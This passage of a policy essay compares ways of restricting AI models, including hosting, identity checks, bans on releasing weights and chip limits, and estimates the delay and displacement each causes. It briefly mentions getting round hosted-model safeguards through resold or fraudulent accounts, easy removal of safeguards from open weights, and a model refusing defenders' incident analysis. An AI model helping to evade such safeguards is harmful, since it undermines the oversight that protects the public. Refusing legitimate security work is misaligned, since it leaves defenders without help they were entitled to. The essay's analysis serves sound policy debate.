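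Some attackers would not have to wait for the open model. A skilled attacker can work out the flaw by comparing the repaired program with the old version. A government with a strong model of its own does not need the open one, and a criminal with a resold account may get past the hosted model's safeguards. The delay also does not help defenders who cannot use the hosted model. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff had 17,000 recorded actions to analyse, and the American model they tried first refused the work.

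Delay also helps less against threats that a software update can't fix. Seven months is a long time in software security, but it is a short time to develop and distribute a vaccine.

### Five controls compared

The conditions lead to different predictions for each point at which a government or company could act.

| Control | Casual users | Committed users | Delay | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
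| Keeping a model hosted | Most accept a refusal or use a weaker model | Some get in through resellers or get round the safeguards | Six to seven months for cyber, at the present gap | Good, because the provider has logs |
| Checking who may use it | Most give up, including many lawful ones | Fewer get in, mostly on someone else's account | Little more than hosting alone | Best for approved users, poor for resold access |
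| Barring the release of weights | Cannot run the model themselves | Turn to weights from other countries | None if one country acts alone, months or more if the main ones do | Better, because more use stays on logged servers |
| Removing published weights | Companies and hobbyists mostly stop | Keep their copies | Almost none | Worse |
| Limiting chips and rented computing power | Little direct effect | Developers slow down, people with small models do not | Perhaps a few months, if enforced | Mixed |

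### Hosting and identity checks

Keeping a model hosted is the most reliable of the five controls because the provider can change which requests it refuses at any time. The older cases offer little to compare with it. When a booter closed, its customers found another within hours, but few companies can build a frontier model. The weak point is control over who uses an account. Intermediaries sold access to ChatGPT in China, and Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's answers. If someone steals the weights, the provider also permanently loses control over how that copy is used.

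Identity checks narrow the group further. The nearest precedent is Fortra's screening of Cobalt Strike's buyers. By Fortra's count, unauthorised copies became much rarer, though court action and police reports also contributed. Organisations are much easier to check than nationalities, which Anthropic could not verify in June. Approving named organisations, as the government did two weeks later for Mythos 5, worked immediately, but small security firms and volunteers who maintain widely used software will be among the last to be approved.

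American law is also unclear on whether the government may demand such checks through export rules. A Harvard Law Review essay on the June order raises the question of whether a company has exported anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the weights of such models never leave the United States, and people abroad get only access to the models' abilities.

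### Stopping a release before it happens

A rule against releasing weights applies before any copies exist, the only stage at which the gun files could have been kept private. Khawam argues that developers lose control once weights are public, and AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse irreversible.

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that required licences to export the weights of some closed models but excluded weights that anyone could download. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong essay, objects that this left most open development outside the controls. The rule excluded published weights because nobody can contain them, but this meant it exempted models that were impossible to withdraw while controlling those that were easier to withdraw. A company could also avoid licensing by publishing its weights. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded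 it in November 2026.

Export controls don't have to exempt published software. Since 2021, US law has treated posting certain gun files online as an export that needs a licence. A similar licence for model weights would probably be challenged in court, as the encryption rules were. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless.

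The larger difficulty for Washington is that it does not control the main supply of open-weight models. Since 2025, according to the Atlantic Council, the strongest ones have come from Chinese companies. If only American companies had to stop publishing, people who wanted the best open model would keep using Chinese ones, and the gap would hardly change. Displacement to open suppliers abroad could approach 100%.

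Beijing might restrict the supply of Chinese models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a July Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options up to barring public release. Nine days after that report, President Xi Jinping urged the world to encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that Xi had also called for AI to stay secure and controllable, and concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

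On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce published draft export limits on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. Its *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) excludes technology already made public through open source or academic papers. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before they sell a listed technology abroad or license it for use there, and must name the recipient, the purpose and the expected price. An open release has no particular recipient and no price, so these requirements are poorly suited to it. It is unclear whether a company could openly release a new model, which is not yet public, without registering first.

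CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treated the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open weights. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing is not stopping releases now but is making clear that it can. The draft's wording is compatible with both readings. If China did bar new releases, the best downloadable models would become outdated, and everyone without a frontier model of their own would fall further behind with each new generation. Developers in other countries would have a reason to release replacements, but the cost of building a model limits how many can.

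*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release between publishing everything and publishing nothing, with safety test results determining how open a model may be. Such a rule would leave most casual and lawful users with the open models they have now. But like any rule on release, it would not stop developers in countries without it from publishing models it restricts.

### Removing weights that are already public

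Most American proposals about Chinese models would apply to software already in circulation, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are on thousands of disks. In late July the White House's science adviser accused Moonshot of copying American models on a large scale, and the Treasury secretary said sanctions and trade blacklisting were "on the table". In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought some listings were almost certain.

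Blacklisting a company, as the United States did to NSO Group, restricts what Americans may supply to it. This would hurt a Chinese laboratory that depends on American chips, but it would not by itself stop anyone from running model weights the laboratory had already published. A ban on use would go further. The past cases suggest that American companies with contracts and lawyers would comply, much as the main Tornado Cash websites went offline almost immediately. Private users could keep running their copies, and foreign hosts would keep offering the weights.

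Authorities can exert some control over the largest models because of their size, but none over models that fit on a personal computer. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) starts by asking what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it, which are the right questions for any proposed ban. The case of the gun files suggests that banning weights that are already public would change who uses them far more than whether they are available.

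This is also the control most likely to push activity underground. Hugging Face can now count downloads and remove modified versions that people report. After a ban, copies would pass between private users, and nobody would count them.

Lawful users would lose something too. Uren says American companies choose these models because they are cheaper, run on a company's own hardware, and have proved useful in security work. He therefore opposes an outright ban, although he expects the flow of strong open models to end soon because governments on both sides have grown uneasy about it. The arguments on all sides involve money. An unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that the leading American laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months, while Anthropic says it has never advocated one.

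### Chips and rented computing power

Controls on chips affect the cost of a replacement, the condition that mattered most in the earlier cases. They have also already caused displacement, as Chinese companies that could not import the best Nvidia chips rented time on them in other countries' data centres.

The new American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and is meant to close that route. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will supply significant computing power to a company with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. The rule exempts recommendation systems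 of the kind online shops use.

The Bureau also tried to anticipate where the business would move next. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting conditions, and the Bureau threatens penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. The police who closed booters took no comparable steps, and the trade moved within days.

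It is too early to see results. AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled in the rule's first two weeks. Delayed business may come back, so this figure is weak evidence of a lasting reduction. The firm also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, and it expects Chinese laboratories to train models at home and serve customers from abroad. The US government would then find it harder to monitor training, although the rule's checks on data centres' customers would help it monitor rented computing.

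Slowing a laboratory's releases can set its users back by less than the added time between releases. Suppose that losing foreign computing power made a Chinese laboratory release a major model once a year instead of every six months. The average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six. If each release still came as close to the frontier as before, the laboratory's average lag would grow by about three months. The lag would grow by more if the laboratory also had to train smaller models, and by less for users who switched to another Chinese laboratory with better access to chips.

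Critics reply that the controls have already failed. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that three years of tightening restrictions opened no durable gap, that the gap narrowed, and that denial may have hastened the loss of the American lead. The gap did narrow, but this doesn't show that the controls failed, because Chinese laboratories might have caught up sooner with unlimited chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around a Shanghai conference, gives some support to both sides. It describes the shortage of computing power as something Chinese laboratories now manage rather than a crisis, but adds that managing it takes engineers' time, which they spend adapting models to domestic chips. Engineers doing that work aren't improving the models, so the controls do seem to hinder the laboratories, though by how much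 is unknown.

Chip controls slow the arrival of new open-weight models, but they don't affect people who run existing models on hardware they already own.

### If a few users are enough

A restriction that drives away nearly everyone can still fail if the few who remain are the most capable. Suppose 1,000 people want to use an AI model to cause a catastrophe. Ten are experts, each with a 5% chance of succeeding in a given year. The other 990 are amateurs, each with a 0.01% chance. The chance that at least one person succeeds that year is about 46%. A restriction that stops every amateur and no expert cuts the number of users by 99% but lowers the chance of a catastrophe only to 40%.

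This is a serious objection to relying on the average results of earlier cases, because those results come mostly from casual users. It applies most strongly to removing published weights and least to chip controls, which limit what even experts can get.

The same example can support restrictions, however. Suppose the model raises each amateur's chance to one in 200. Without a restriction, the chance of a catastrophe is then more than 99%. A restriction that stops only the amateurs lowers it to 40%, so deterring casual users would help a great deal. Booters had a somewhat similar effect on amateurs' abilities, since they let teenagers launch attacks that they could not have built themselves.

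Much of the disagreement over restricting AI models therefore depends on how much a model adds to a novice's chance of success compared with an expert's. Researchers can measure this by giving novices and experts a harmless version of a dangerous task, with and without the model, but they cannot measure it from records of displacement.

Uren cites research from May 2026 showing that people can quickly and easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Once one expert shares an altered model, amateurs can use it too, so more people will have a model without safeguards than have the skill to remove them.

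### Hidden misuse and concentrated power

Opponents warn that restrictions hide misuse, and the older cases partly support this. Tornado Cash's remaining depositors became harder to identify after the sanctions, and some makers of deepfakes moved their most extreme material to an encrypted app.

For AI models, though, whether a restriction hides activity depends on how visible the activity was before. A person who runs an open-weight model at home is already invisible, and a restriction that moves them to a hosted model puts their requests in the provider's logs. Bans on weights that are already public and limits that push training into China carry the greatest risk of hiding activity. Limits on new releases probably carry the least. They could still do harm if developers responded by training in secret, but training a frontier model takes so many chips that hiding it is much harder than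 hiding a forum.

The objection about power is harder to answer from past cases, because none of them gave a few suppliers control of something whole economies use. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog essay, argues that an open-weight model is the only kind of AI that can truly belong to its user, and that this could matter enormously if the economy comes to depend on AI. It also concedes that open weights make gatekeeping impossible and let criminals use the models for crime. The June order gave some support to the worry about dependence, because one letter from Washington cut off two models' customers everywhere.

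In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), the former official Saif Khan predicted that much of the rest of the world would lean towards Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin. But China's October draft shows that the supply of open-weight models can also depend on a government. Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep it, but they will get the next version only if its maker and the maker's government allow it.

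Part of the concern about power is who would run the restrictions. Under a tiered system, whoever sets the tests decides which companies may publish, and the companies best placed to advise on the tests are the ones that sell hosted models. Amodei, who runs such a company, is among those who want mandatory testing. The White House's voluntary framework covers cyber risk in certain closed models. The Next Web reported in August that it had not been extended to open models, which therefore had no federal review before release, even though nobody can withdraw them afterward.
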